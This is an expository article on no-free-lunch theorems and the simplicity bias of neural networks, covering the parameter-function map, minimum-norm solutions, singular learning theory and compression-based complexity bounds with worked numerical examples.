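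Counting errors on all inputs rather than only the unseen ones rarely matters in practice. With forty yes-or-no attributes, all combinations equally common, and a sample of under a million, Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that the two kinds of error differ on average by less than about one in a million. Averaging over tasks matters more, because some learners can be better than others even if every learner fails on some task. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot about predicting infinite sequences. In that setting, for every learner there is another that does well in all the same cases and in some others too, so no learner is best.

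### Learning the bias from experience

A learner that needs a bias could try reusing one that has worked before. Suppose our buyer has visited ten markets and learned the label of every cell in each, and in all ten the good mangoes formed a rectangle. She would naturally look for a rectangle in the eleventh.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies to this as well. If we treat the number of the market as the input and the whole labelling of the grid as the output, she has an ordinary learning problem with $2^{100}$ possible outputs and ten examples. More generally, suppose there are $N$ problems, each with $n$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs per input, and we know the complete answers to the first $m$. There are $k^{(N-m)n}$ ways to fill in the rest, and the same number of them, $k^{(N-m-1)n}$, go with each possible answer to the next problem. The ten rectangles are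 therefore no evidence for an eleventh unless she already assumes that later markets resemble earlier ones. If she defends that assumption by saying that it has worked so far, she relies on it again, a circularity that David Hume described in the eighteenth century.

Selection can preserve right answers to old questions without making right answers to new ones any more common. Ebtekar and colleagues show this in a toy model based on the modulo-19 example. The model tests whether evolution escapes the circle, since our microbial ancestors presumably knew very little and yet their descendants learn rather well. An infinite population of creatures contains every function from the nineteen inputs to the nineteen outputs in equal numbers, and each creature computes one of them. Each day brings one input $x$, and only the creatures that answer $x$ survive. If the first three inputs are 4, 8 and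 11, one creature in 6,859 survives to the fourth day, and all the survivors answer correctly on those three inputs. On a new input, however, only one in nineteen of them survives, the same proportion as on the first day.

A slight bias in the starting population changes this. Suppose 1% of the creatures compute $f_1$ and the other 99% are spread evenly as before. After three days, about 98.6% of the survivors compute $f_1$, and nearly all of the survivors live through the fourth day. If the 1% had computed $f_2$ instead, about 98.6% of the survivors would compute $f_2$, and fewer than one in a thousand would survive a new input. Selection amplifies the initial bias in both cases, but only the bias towards $f_1$ helps the creatures survive new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues think that the real starting population was far from uniform, because some functions are easier for molecules to compute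 than others. If so, evolution could learn, but its initial bias did not come from selection.

### Is the uniform average an assumption about the world?

Critics of the theorems mostly object to the equal weights. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, observe that under a uniform distribution over the sky's possible colours through time, green is as likely as blue tomorrow even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years. Rao and colleagues, in a 1995 paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, called the uniform distribution the definition of a universe "in which learning is impossible". On this reading, the averaged theorem shows only that nobody can predict fair coin flips.

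The criticism also resolves an apparent contradiction with learning theory. A learner that picks the function with the lowest training error from a list of $N$ has, on any task, an expected risk within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2m}}$$

of the best function on the list. With a thousand functions and ten thousand labels, this is about 0.019. A perverse learner that picks the function with the highest training error comes equally close to the worst. So the first learner seems clearly better, but according to Wolpert's theorem both have an average error of 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that the two results are compatible. When there are very many inputs and we weight all tasks equally, the best and the worst functions on the list both have a risk of about 1/2 on almost every task, so it hardly matters which one a learner picks.

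Wolpert says that he uses a uniform distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms and that the theorems are not an argument for assuming one. He also points out, as critics tend to miss, that we cannot choose an algorithm just by showing that the real distribution is non-uniform. Some non-uniform distributions give no learner any advantage. Suppose the number of good cells on the mango grid is always even, and all labellings of that kind are equally likely. This regularity excludes half of all labellings. But as long as two or more cells are untasted, each is still as likely to be good as not, so no learner can beat chance.

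Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert goes too far in arguing that anyone who trusts an algorithm must first show that the true distribution over tasks favours it. They reply that Wolpert has not justified his own distribution, and that it is unclear what it would mean for the universe to draw learning tasks at random. Their objection seems right as a reply to the claim that all learners are equivalent. It does not affect the worst-case theorem, which they accept and which needs no distribution over tasks.

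### A free lunch for simple targets

Lattimore and Hutter replace the equal weights with weights that favour simplicity. They use Ray Solomonoff's distribution, in which every program that prints a given list of labels adds $2^{-\ell}$ to that list's weight, where $\ell$ is the program's length, so short programs contribute the most. They prove that, under this distribution, some learner has an expected error below 1/2.

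The proof relies on a single very simple labelling. "Every mango is good" has a short program on a grid of any size, so its weight stays above some fixed amount as the grid grows. A labelling that is good everywhere except at one or two particular cells needs a program that identifies those cells, so its weight shrinks towards zero. If the sample contains all but a few cells and every sampled cell is good, answering "good" for the rest is better than guessing. For every other sample, the learner can use whichever of the two constant answers is better on average, which is never worse than guessing. The result is "extremely weak", as Lattimore and Hutter say, because the learner sees nearly every cell and its advantage may still be tiny.

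They have a more useful result for a learner that returns the simplest function that fits, where "simplest" refers to a close relative of Kolmogorov complexity. When the sample is a small, randomly chosen part of a large and easily described set of inputs, the learner's error on the remaining inputs is at most roughly

$$\frac{2K(f)}{m},$$

where $f$ is the target function and $m$ the number of examples. Take a grid of a million cells and a sample of 100,000. If the target has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 2%. If the target has no pattern, its complexity is about a million bits, and the bound comes to 20, which is useless because no error can exceed 1. The learner is the same in both cases.

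How well a learner does also depends on how the sample is drawn. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the correct label for each is its first bit. If the sample consists of the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest function that fits is probably the one that always answers 0, which is wrong about all eight of the others. A random sample would probably have included some strings that begin with 0 and some that begin with 1.

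No computer can run this learner exactly, but the main objection is Wolpert's, that work of this kind doesn't refute the theorems because it assumes a particular distribution over tasks and then derives the consequences. He is correct, and Lattimore and Hutter state the assumption openly. They call it a universal bias, on the grounds that it favours no style of structured problem over another. Their results show that a simplicity bias helps if tasks tend to be simple, but don't establish whether they do. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a related bias without that assumption, by bounding how much better any rival predictor available to us could do.

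### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead respond to the theorems by questioning what counts as a learning algorithm. The theorems treat a learner as a rule that takes only data, but many standard methods also take a class of functions or some other model that the user supplies. For example, minimising training error on the sample from the modulo-19 example returns $f_1$ if the user supplies the class of lines, and $f_2$ if the user supplies the class that begins with $x^3-4x^2$. We can't say what the method does with the sample until someone has chosen a class, so it makes little sense to ask whether the method alone suits the world.

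We can require the learner to do nearly as well as possible with whatever class it receives, and the bound of $\sqrt{\ln N/(2m)}$ shows that it does. Cross-validation has a similar guarantee. Given enough data, it does nearly as well as the best of the algorithms it chooses among, while anti-cross-validation does about as badly as the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that we have good reason to prefer cross-validation, whatever the average over all tasks is.

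Wolpert objects that guarantees of this type fix the target and average over the samples that could have been drawn, whereas a person using the algorithm has one sample and does not know the target. To get from the guarantee to an expected error given that sample, we need a distribution over targets, which is the assumption the guarantee was supposed to avoid. This is part of a long dispute between Bayesian and other statisticians, and learning theory alone is unlikely to settle it.

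Sterkenburg and Grünwald's approach makes the demand for justification more manageable. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that although every inductive inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. The buyer needs a reason to think that some rectangle separates good mangoes from bad ones fairly well, rather than a principle about the uniformity of nature. She may have such a reason if she knows something about how mangoes ripen. That knowledge rests on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own, so the regress remains. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, but add that the regress soon leads out of machine learning and into the general problem of induction.

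The reply works less well for neural networks, as they also acknowledge. A large network can fit almost any labels, so choosing it as the model rules out very little. Much of the bias comes from the optimiser, so a guarantee relative to the model alone is little help in predicting how well the network will do.

### A match, but not necessarily a simple one

Wolpert summarises the positive content of the theorems in a formula. In a simplified form, the expected error on unseen inputs, after a learner $A$ has received a sample $S$, is

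$$\sum_f P(f\mid S)\; e\big(A(S),f\big).$$

Here $P(f\mid S)$ is the probability that $f$ is the target function given the sample, and $e(A(S),f)$ is the share of unseen inputs on which the learner's function disagrees with $f$. The first factor depends on the world and the second on the learner. The sum is small when the learner returns a function close to the targets that carry most of the probability. Wolpert calls such a learner "aligned" with the distribution of problems. With two labels, if all functions that fit the sample are equally probable, the sum is 1/2 for every learner.

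Simplicity does not appear in the formula because a learner's bias can match a complex target function as well as a simple one. Suppose the rectangle learner does well in a market with a million cells, and we toss a coin for each cell and record the results. A second market has the same mix of mangoes, but the correct label is reversed in every cell whose coin came up heads. This new target function almost certainly has no short description, and the rectangle learner would do hardly better than chance on it. A learner with the coin record built in can undo the reversals in its sample, run the rectangle learner, and then reverse the same cells in the result. Its risk in the second market is exactly the rectangle learner's risk in the first, even though both its bias and the target are about as complex as they could be.

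Someone would have had to build the right million coin tosses into that learner, and a general preference for complex functions would not have been enough. As Lattimore and Hutter note, almost all functions are patternless, so a bias towards patternless functions is hardly different from no bias. Simple functions are few enough for a learner to give each one substantial weight, which makes simplicity a convenient bias but not necessarily the right one for a given task.

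The theorems therefore support only part of Furman's claim. They show that a learner must have a bias and that the bias must suit the task. To conclude that the bias must be towards simplicity, we must also assume that the tasks we care about tend to have simple target functions, which no theorem in this family proves.

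## How neural networks come to favour simple functions

Because nobody programs a preference for simple functions into a neural network, any such preference must come from how weights map to functions, from the route the optimiser takes through the possible weights, or from both.

### Drawing weights at random

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings usually give the same function. For example, we can swap two hidden units, along with all their connections, without changing any output. We can find out which functions take up most of the weight space by repeatedly drawing weights at random and recording the function they give. The long-run share of draws that give a function $f$ is its frequency, $P(f)$. It depends on the architecture and on how we draw the weights, but not on any training data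 or optimiser.

For a very small network we can work out the frequencies by hand. Take a single unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+c$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If we draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ evenly from between −1 and 1, the sixteen possible functions have these frequencies:

| Function | Frequency of each |
|---|---|
| "Always 0" and "always 1" | 13/48 |
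| "Both inputs are 1" and its opposite | 1/48 |
| "Exactly one input is 1" and its opposite | 0 |
| The other ten | 2/48 |

If all sixteen functions were equally likely, each would have a frequency of 3/48. The two constant functions each come up more than four times as often, and together account for over half of all draws.

### The simplicity bound

*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) gives a general reason why, for many rules that turn inputs into outputs, very frequent outputs should be simple. In a neural network's parameter-function map, the inputs are weight settings and the outputs are functions.

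Suppose a short program can compute the map from weights to functions. It can go through every weight setting, at some finite precision, and list each function with its frequency $P(f)$. A standard code then gives each function a codeword of about $1-\log_2 P(f)$ bits, so frequent functions get short codewords. A function that comes up once in 1,024 draws gets about 11 bits. The program and the codeword together are enough to rebuild the function, so its Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ is at most $-\log_2 P(f)$ plus a constant that covers the program. Rearranging this shows that $P(f)$ is at most $2^{-K(f)}$, up to a constant factor. The bound holds even though the program would take far too long to run in practice, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on a program's length and not its running time.

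Since nobody can compute $K$, Dingle and colleagues replace it with a computable substitute $\tilde K$, usually based on Lempel-Ziv compression, and allow for the mismatch with two constants:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Both constants depend on the map but not on $f$. The constant $a$ sets how fast the limit falls as complexity rises, and Dingle and colleagues estimate it as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest value of $\tilde K$. The constant $b$, which they write with the opposite sign, shifts the whole limit up or down. They estimate it as 0 by default, and a small number of random draws is usually enough to improve the estimate. Suppose there are $2^{128}$ functions and the most complex has a $\tilde K$ of 160. Then $a$ is 0.8, and with $b=0$ the frequency is at most one in 65,536 for a function of complexity 20 and at most one in $10^{24}$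 for a function of complexity 100.

Replacing $K$ with $\tilde K$ is an approximation that needs testing, and the argument also has conditions. The map must be nonlinear, with many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. Its outputs must not be mostly pseudorandom, like the digits of π, which a compressor would wrongly count as complex. Most importantly, the map itself must be simple. Dingle and colleagues show why with a map built from a random 32-by-32 matrix, which takes many bits to describe. This map is strongly biased, with over half of its inputs producing fewer than 0.1% of its outputs, but the common outputs are not especially simple. When they used a matrix with a short description instead, the common outputs were simple. The common outputs were also simple in models of RNA folding, circadian rhythms and plant growth. A network's architecture also has a short description compared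 with most of the functions it can compute.

The bound shows that a frequent function must be simple, but not that a simple function must be frequent. On a universal computer both are true, because the shortest program for an output is one of the possible inputs, so a random program produces that output with probability at least $2^{-K}$. The second is not guaranteed for a neural network. "Exactly one input is 1" is about as easy to describe as "both inputs are 1", but our single unit can't compute it.

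Dingle and colleagues expect most draws to produce functions whose probability is close to the limit, even though many functions fall far below it. Both can be true because a few functions account for most draws. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* adds that outputs with probabilities far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are simple, so together these outputs cannot account for many draws.

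### Sampling functions of seven inputs

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested the idea on a network small enough for the same function to turn up more than once. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of forty units, and one yes-or-no output. The units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on their total input if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. Seven inputs can form 128 strings, so a function is a list of 128 labels, and there are $2^{128}$ possible functions (about $3.4\times10^{38}$). Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network could express almost all of them.

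If all the functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would have a chance of only about one in $7\times10^{18}$ of producing any function twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues made that many draws, and the frequencies they found spanned as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size can show. When they ranked the functions from most to least common, the frequency of the function at rank $r$ closely followed

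$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}\approx\frac{1}{88.7\,r}.$$

This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies in a language, and here it has no adjustable constants. According to this curve, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of draws, the tenth most common for 0.11%, and the thousandth for about one draw in 89,000. If the curve holds down to the last rank, frequencies vary by about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can show only about ten of those orders, so most of the range is an extrapolation.

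When Valle Pérez and colleagues drew a network's weights at random, all the functions that came up often had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The pattern was similar when they measured complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula they could find for a function, or by how often its output changes when one input bit does. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

They could not count repetitions in a larger network. Instead, they drew 250 sets of random weights for a four-layer image network, recorded how each set labelled the same thousand CIFAR10 photographs, and used a mathematical approximation to estimate the frequency of each labelling. The more frequent labellings were again simpler. This result is more relevant to practice than the seven-input one, but less direct.

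### Two meanings of "simplicity bias"

People use "simplicity bias" to mean either that any given simple function is more likely to be drawn than any given complex one, or that the function drawn is usually simple. The first claim has exceptions, since some simple functions are rare, but even without them it would not imply the second. There are far more complex functions than simple ones, so each complex function could be very rare and most draws could still be complex.

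Suppose there are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, and each has a frequency proportional to $2^{-aK}$. The chance that a draw has complexity $K$ is then proportional to

$$2^K\times 2^{-aK}=2^{(1-a)K}.$$

With $a=0.8$, the first claim is true and the second is false. Any given function of complexity 20 is $2^{64}$ times as likely as any given function of complexity 100. But there are $2^{80}$ times as many functions of complexity 100, so a draw is $2^{16}$ (about 65,000) times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 20.

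If $a=1$, the bias exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions, and a draw is equally likely to have any complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) report a bias of this strength in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. A typical draw is still not simple, but draws are far simpler than they would be without the bias. On a complexity scale from 0 to 128, about a third of them would have a complexity of 43 or less. If all functions were equally likely, fewer than one in $10^{25}$ would.

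The Zipf curve also suggests that a typical draw does not produce one of the very common functions. The million most common functions would account for only about 16% of draws, and the $10^{19}$ most common for roughly half.

The first claim matters more for learning, because the training data rule out most of the complex functions. Suppose the network has to fit the labels of 64 of the 128 inputs. A function unrelated to the target has about one chance in $2^{64}$ of fitting them all, whereas the target is certain to fit. If the target had a frequency of $2^{-20}$, a draw that fits the sample would be about $2^{44}$ times more likely to be the target than one of the unrelated functions. Functions that differ from the target at only a few inputs are more likely to fit the sample, so a draw that fits may still make some errors.

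### Why simple functions have so many weight settings

The simplicity bound shows that complex functions must be rare, but it doesn't identify which simple functions are common. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo et al., 2024) offers a more concrete mechanism: a wide network contains many narrow ones.

In a network with twenty inputs and one hidden layer of a hundred units, each hidden unit has twenty incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight. The output unit also has a bias, so the network has 2,201 parameters. Each is set to −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If two hidden units are enough to compute some function, the network computes it whenever the 22 parameters of each of those units and the output bias have the right values, and the outgoing weights of the other 98 units are 0. This fixes 45 + 98 = 143 parameters and leaves the other 2,058 free to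 take any values, so the function's frequency is at least $3^{-143}$. If a function needs all hundred units, none of them can be switched off in this way to free its other parameters.

To turn a frequency into a prediction about risk, we can use a theorem that Valle Pérez and colleagues apply to neural networks. Imagine a learner that draws random weights over and over until a draw fits all $m$ training examples. Let $P(S)$ be the chance that a single draw fits them. Then the learner's expected risk $\epsilon$ satisfies

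$$-\ln(1-\epsilon)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1},$$

except for an unlucky share $\delta$ of samples. If the two-unit function is the target, every draw that computes it fits the sample, so $P(S)$ is at least $3^{-143}$. With 2,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the expected risk is at most about 8%. If we had to get all 2,201 numbers right, the limit would be above 60%, even after allowing for swapped units. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the size of the narrow network that would be enough, and much less on the size of the wide one that we train. Buzaglo and colleagues prove results of this kind in general.

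Valle Pérez and colleagues also calculated the bound for real images, after merging the ten classes into two and training on 10,000 examples. For a four-layer image network, the bound was 13.4% on MNIST, 17.5% on a similar collection of clothing pictures, and 48.5% on CIFAR10. The true errors were 2.3%, 7.1% and 32.0%. The bounds are loose, but they rank the three tasks in the same order as the true errors, and both rise with the share of random labels.

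Not every architecture has this bias. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues examined untrained networks with different components and concluded that simplicity bias depends on design choices rather than being inherent to neural networks. One such choice is the activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its output. ReLU networks tend to compute simple functions whether their weights are small or large. With other activation functions, such as sine waves, larger weights lead to more complex functions. Teney and colleagues could build networks biased towards almost any level of complexity.

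ReLUs are insensitive to the size of the weights. If a ReLU network has no biases, doubling every weight multiplies its output by a positive number, so its yes-or-no answers stay the same. By contrast, in the family of curves $\sin(ax)$ that Vapnik used, the size of $a$ determines how often the curve switches between positive and negative. A value of $a$ drawn from a wide range will nearly always be large, so the curve will switch very rapidly.

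The strength of the simplicity bias can be adjusted in networks that use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped activation function. In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) finds that increasing the variance of the initial weights can take such a network from $a=1$ to $a<1$, where the bias is too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions and the network generalises poorly. Furman's statement about neural networks should therefore be limited to commonly used designs. Engineers may have settled on these designs partly because a simplicity bias suited their tasks, although it does harm on some tasks.

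### Minimum-norm solutions

The optimiser can add a bias of its own, and the clearest example is linear regression with more weights than examples. Suppose a model predicts $y$ as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and the sample is a single example with inputs 1 and 2 and output 5. Any weights with

$$w_1+2w_2=5$$

fit it exactly, including $(5,0)$, $(3,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(-1,3)$. Nothing in the equation favours one of these over another.

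Gradient descent changes the weights step by step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For half the squared error, the gradient is $(w_1+2w_2-5)$ times the input $(1,2)$, so every step is a multiple of $(1,2)$. If we start at $(0,0)$ with a step size of 0.1, the first step takes us to $(0.5,1)$ and the second to $(0.75,1.5)$. Each step halves the error, and the weights stay on the line through the origin and $(1,2)$. This line is perpendicular to the line of solutions and meets it at $(1,2)$, so gradient descent ends at the solution closest to the origin. Its length, or norm, is about 2.2, compared with 3.2 for $(3,1)$ and 5 for $(5,0)$.

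The same thing happens with any number of weights. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the inputs of the examples, none of which is a combination of the others, and $y$ lists the outputs, gradient descent from zero with a small enough step size ends at

$$w=X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y,$$

which has the smallest norm of all exact solutions. The optimiser therefore chooses among functions that fit equally well, although nobody asked it to keep the weights small.

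But the solution with the smallest norm may not have the shortest description. The solution $(5,0)$ ignores the second input, so many people would call it simpler than the minimum-norm solution, $(1,2)$. If the true rule is "five times the first input", then for the inputs 1 and 0 the minimum-norm solution predicts 1 when the correct answer is 5. The norm was also a poor guide to test error in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted the MNIST training digits exactly with a minimum-norm solution. When they first processed the images with a standard set of filters, the solution's norm rose from about 220 to 390, but its test error fell by half.

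For some networks, a small norm does correspond to a short description. Mingard's thesis studies a simplified network with discrete weights, whose architectures correspond one-to-one with logical formulas made of "and" clauses joined by "or", such as "green and firm, or brown and soft". The length of the shortest such formula for a function determines the smallest weight norm with which the network can compute it, and functions with short formulas are exponentially more frequent among random draws. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, strengthens this bias and significantly improves generalisation.

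Formula length is only one kind of simplicity. One line of code can compute the parity of seven bits, but a formula of this type needs 64 clauses with seven conditions each.

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) proves a related result for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. It defines a weighted norm of the network's parameters and bounds it above and below in terms of the size of the smallest circuit of logic gates that approximates the function. The result applies to functions that need fairly large circuits for an accurate approximation. For these, finding the smallest norm that fits the data amounts to finding a circuit that is not too far from the smallest possible. A network with a small norm must therefore compute something that a modest circuit could also compute, but the result doesn't establish whether gradient descent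 reaches a small norm in a deep network. The argument from linear regression doesn't carry over, because it relies on the gradient always pointing along the inputs, which isn't true in a deep network.

### Weight-space volume or the optimiser?

Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from the optimiser. According to one account, simple functions occupy a much larger volume of weight space than complex ones, and the optimiser finds functions roughly in proportion to their volume. In the strongest version, a trained network is like the first random draw that fits the sample. The chance of ending with a function $f$ that fits is then

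$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

and functions that don't fit have no chance. This is Bayes' rule, with the frequencies of random draws as the prior, so people describe the account as nearly Bayesian. Chris Mingard, Joar Skalse and their co-authors defend it in a 2021 paper called *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples.

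In linear regression, the volume and optimiser accounts give the same distribution of solutions. Suppose we draw the starting weights from a bell curve centred on zero. Gradient descent moves them only along the direction $(1,2)$, so the part of the starting point at right angles to $(1,2)$ stays the same. From $(4,-2)$, for example, it ends at $(5,0)$. Over many random starts, the endpoints spread out around $(1,2)$ along the line of solutions. Their distribution is the same as if we had drawn weights from the same bell curve and kept only those that fit the data.

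In other networks, training and randomly drawing the parameters can produce functions with different frequencies, so Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the two on their seven-input network. They trained it on 118 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 1,024 functions that fit, and recorded how often training produced each one. They then calculated how often random drawing would produce each one, using a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of an infinitely wide network. For two training methods, the observed and calculated frequencies had a correlation of 0.99.

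That agreement depends on the variance chosen for the random weights, however. With a lower variance, the correlations fell to 0.72 and 0.66. Neither of the two methods was plain SGD, because plain SGD often failed to fit the sample. Valle Pérez and colleagues also measured the variance of the weights in networks they had trained on images. It was about a tenth of what they had assumed, and with the measured value the risk bounds rose above 50%. They take this as a possible sign that SGD favours better solutions than random drawing would.

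Experiments that change the optimiser also support the volume account. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing SGD with gradient descent on the full training set changed test accuracy by at most a few percentage points. Changing the architecture had a much larger effect in experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

A more direct test is to find a network's weights without using gradients. In the 2023 paper *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until each network classified a small training set perfectly. These networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD. This shows that a network can generalise without gradient descent, at least when the training set is small.

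Nobody can repeat the test with a large training set. If random draws that fit 10,000 MNIST images had the same 2.3% error as the trained network, then by the theorem above a single draw would fit with a probability of at most about one in $10^{95}$. For realistic training sets, we can only compare SGD with approximations to random drawing, which mostly rely on infinitely wide networks.

With small samples, the comparison doesn't always support the volume account. Peleg and Hein (*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, 2024) compared random and SGD-trained networks that fitted the same data. Widening the networks improved generalisation only with SGD, so Peleg and Hein attribute that benefit to the optimiser. Deepening them worsened generalisation in both cases, which they attribute to the architecture.

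Mingard's more recent thesis also limits the 2021 paper's nearly Bayesian account to some neural networks. According to the thesis, optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but the approximation breaks down when networks learn features, meaning that their hidden units come to respond to patterns useful for the task.

Furman makes a different objection, about functions that exist in weight space but gradient descent hardly ever finds. A pseudorandom function is a short program with a secret key, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. A network of moderate size can compute one, because networks can imitate small circuits. Suppose 10,000 bits can specify such weights. The function then has a frequency of at least $2^{-10{,}000}$, so by the same theorem, a learner that drew random weights until they fitted 100,000 examples would have an expected risk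 of at most about 7%.

On these cryptographic tasks, drawing weights at random until they fit the examples would eventually produce a function that generalises, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe. Gradient descent finishes in a reasonable time, so it cannot find such a function unless the cryptography is broken. It will either fail to fit the examples or fit them with a function that is wrong on about half of new inputs. The two methods therefore give very different results on these tasks, even though the target has a short description and a definite share of the weight space. This means the volume account cannot be right for every task. It may still be approximately right for photographs, where gradient descent does find functions that generalise.

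### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies degenerate weight settings. A setting is degenerate if we can change some of the weights with little or no effect on the function. The learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures this degeneracy. Near a setting that computes the true function, the volume of weights whose excess error is below a small amount $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. If all $d$ weights matter independently, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, and degeneracy makes it smaller. Among equally accurate regions of weight space, a Bayesian learner with enough data concentrates on those with the smallest $\lambda$, because they have the most volume.

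Some researchers see this as an explanation of simplicity bias, on the grounds that simple functions leave more weights unused. Critics reply that nothing in the theory requires degenerate settings to compute simple functions. A model with one weight $u$ shows the problem. Let $C$ be a complicated function and $D$ a simple one, and let the model compute

$$f_u=C+u^3(D-C).$$

At $u=0$ this is $C$, and at $u=1$ it is $D$. Any $u$ between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a function that differs from $C$ by at most a thousandth of the difference between $C$ and $D$. To get equally close to $D$, $u$ must be within about 0.0003 of 1. The complicated function, $C$, therefore has about 300 times as much volume as the simple one, $D$, and is also more degenerate. If we replaced $u^3$ with $1-(1-u)^3$, the simple function would have more volume and be more degenerate instead.

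Defenders of the theory accept that such models exist but consider them contrived. They also point out that $\lambda$ was never meant to measure complexity independently of the model. In a neural network, degeneracy often arises because the function needs fewer units than the network has. If three hidden units are enough and the network has four, we can set the fourth unit's outgoing weight to zero and choose its incoming weights freely, or make it a copy of another unit and divide the outgoing weight between them in any proportion. Buzaglo and colleagues use the same redundancy.

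Both sides generally expect low $\lambda$ and simplicity to go together in neural networks, but they disagree about whether the theory explains why. The critics seem to be right that it does not, because the link between degeneracy and simplicity depends on how networks turn weights into functions, and the theory's general theorems also apply to models where the link is reversed. The critics also object that these theorems describe what happens as the sample grows without limit, while the puzzle is why networks generalise from relatively small samples. For a particular network, $\lambda$ can still help to estimate how much weight space a function occupies, which drawing weights at random cannot do if the network is large.

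## Why real tasks often have simple solutions

Furman claims that real tasks tend to have simple target functions. The claim would be circular if "simple" meant only "easy for a neural network", so the evidence for it should be a measurement of the task that does not depend on how well any network does on new examples.

Such a measurement has to include the labels. In the random-label experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the photographs kept their regularities, but the labels followed no pattern. The most important quantity is therefore the complexity of the labels given the inputs, $K(Y\mid X)$, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the list of labels $Y$ from the list of inputs $X$.

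### From predictions to short descriptions

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, put an upper limit on this quantity by using a classifier as a compressor. Suppose two people have the same inputs, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them to the other. If both have a classifier that assigns a probability to each possible label, they can use a code that spends fewer bits on likely labels. A label with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.07 bits for 0.95 and 4.3 bits for 0.05. A standard method called arithmetic coding encodes the labels together, so the whole message is at most two bits longer than the sum of these lengths.

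The receiver needs the classifier too, so its description counts as part of the message:

$$K(Y\mid X)\le \sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)+K(p)+2\log_2 K(p)+c.$$

Here $K(p)$ is the complexity of the classifier, the term after it is the extra length needed to mark where the classifier's description ends, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the programming language.

A plain list of labels for 1,000 mangoes from the 1,000-by-1,000 grid takes 1,000 bits. If some rectangle labels 950 of the mangoes correctly, and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to the rectangle's predictions, the 950 correct labels take about 70 bits and the 50 exceptions about 216. Adding the two spare bits and rounding up gives 289 bits. Identifying the rectangle takes another 38 bits, and giving the error rate to the nearest per cent takes 7. The whole message is 334 bits long, about a third of the length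 of the list.

There are fewer than $2^{335}$ messages of that length or shorter, but $2^{1000}$ possible lists of labels. If the labels were coin flips, the chance of compressing them this far would be less than one in $10^{200}$. Searching for a rectangle that matched by chance wouldn't help much, because one that matched 570 of the 1,000 flips would save only about 14 bits, less than the 38 it takes to identify it.

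This calculation leaves out the program that decodes the message. Leaving it out is fair if somebody wrote the program before seeing the labels, because then it can't contain information about them. But a limit on $K$ in an ordinary programming language has to include it. Goldblum and colleagues needed about 2.5 kilobytes of code, or 20,000 bits, for their networks and decoder. With that much code included, a thousand mangoes would show no compression. Each label saves about 0.71 bits, so it would take about 28,000 labels to offset the code's length.

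### Incompressible labels

The same inequality leads to a no-free-lunch theorem. Most lists of random labels have no short description, so a classifier that assigns high probabilities to the right labels must have a long description itself. If we draw $n$ labels uniformly from $C$ classes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier satisfies

$$\mathrm{CE}(p)\ge \ln C-\frac{\ln 2}{n}\Big(K(p)+2\log_2K(p)+\log_2\tfrac1\delta+c\Big).$$

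The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}(p)$ is the average of $-\ln p(y_i\mid x_i)$ over the dataset. A classifier that gives every class the same probability has a cross-entropy of $\ln C$, so the theorem limits how much any classifier can improve on an uninformed guess.

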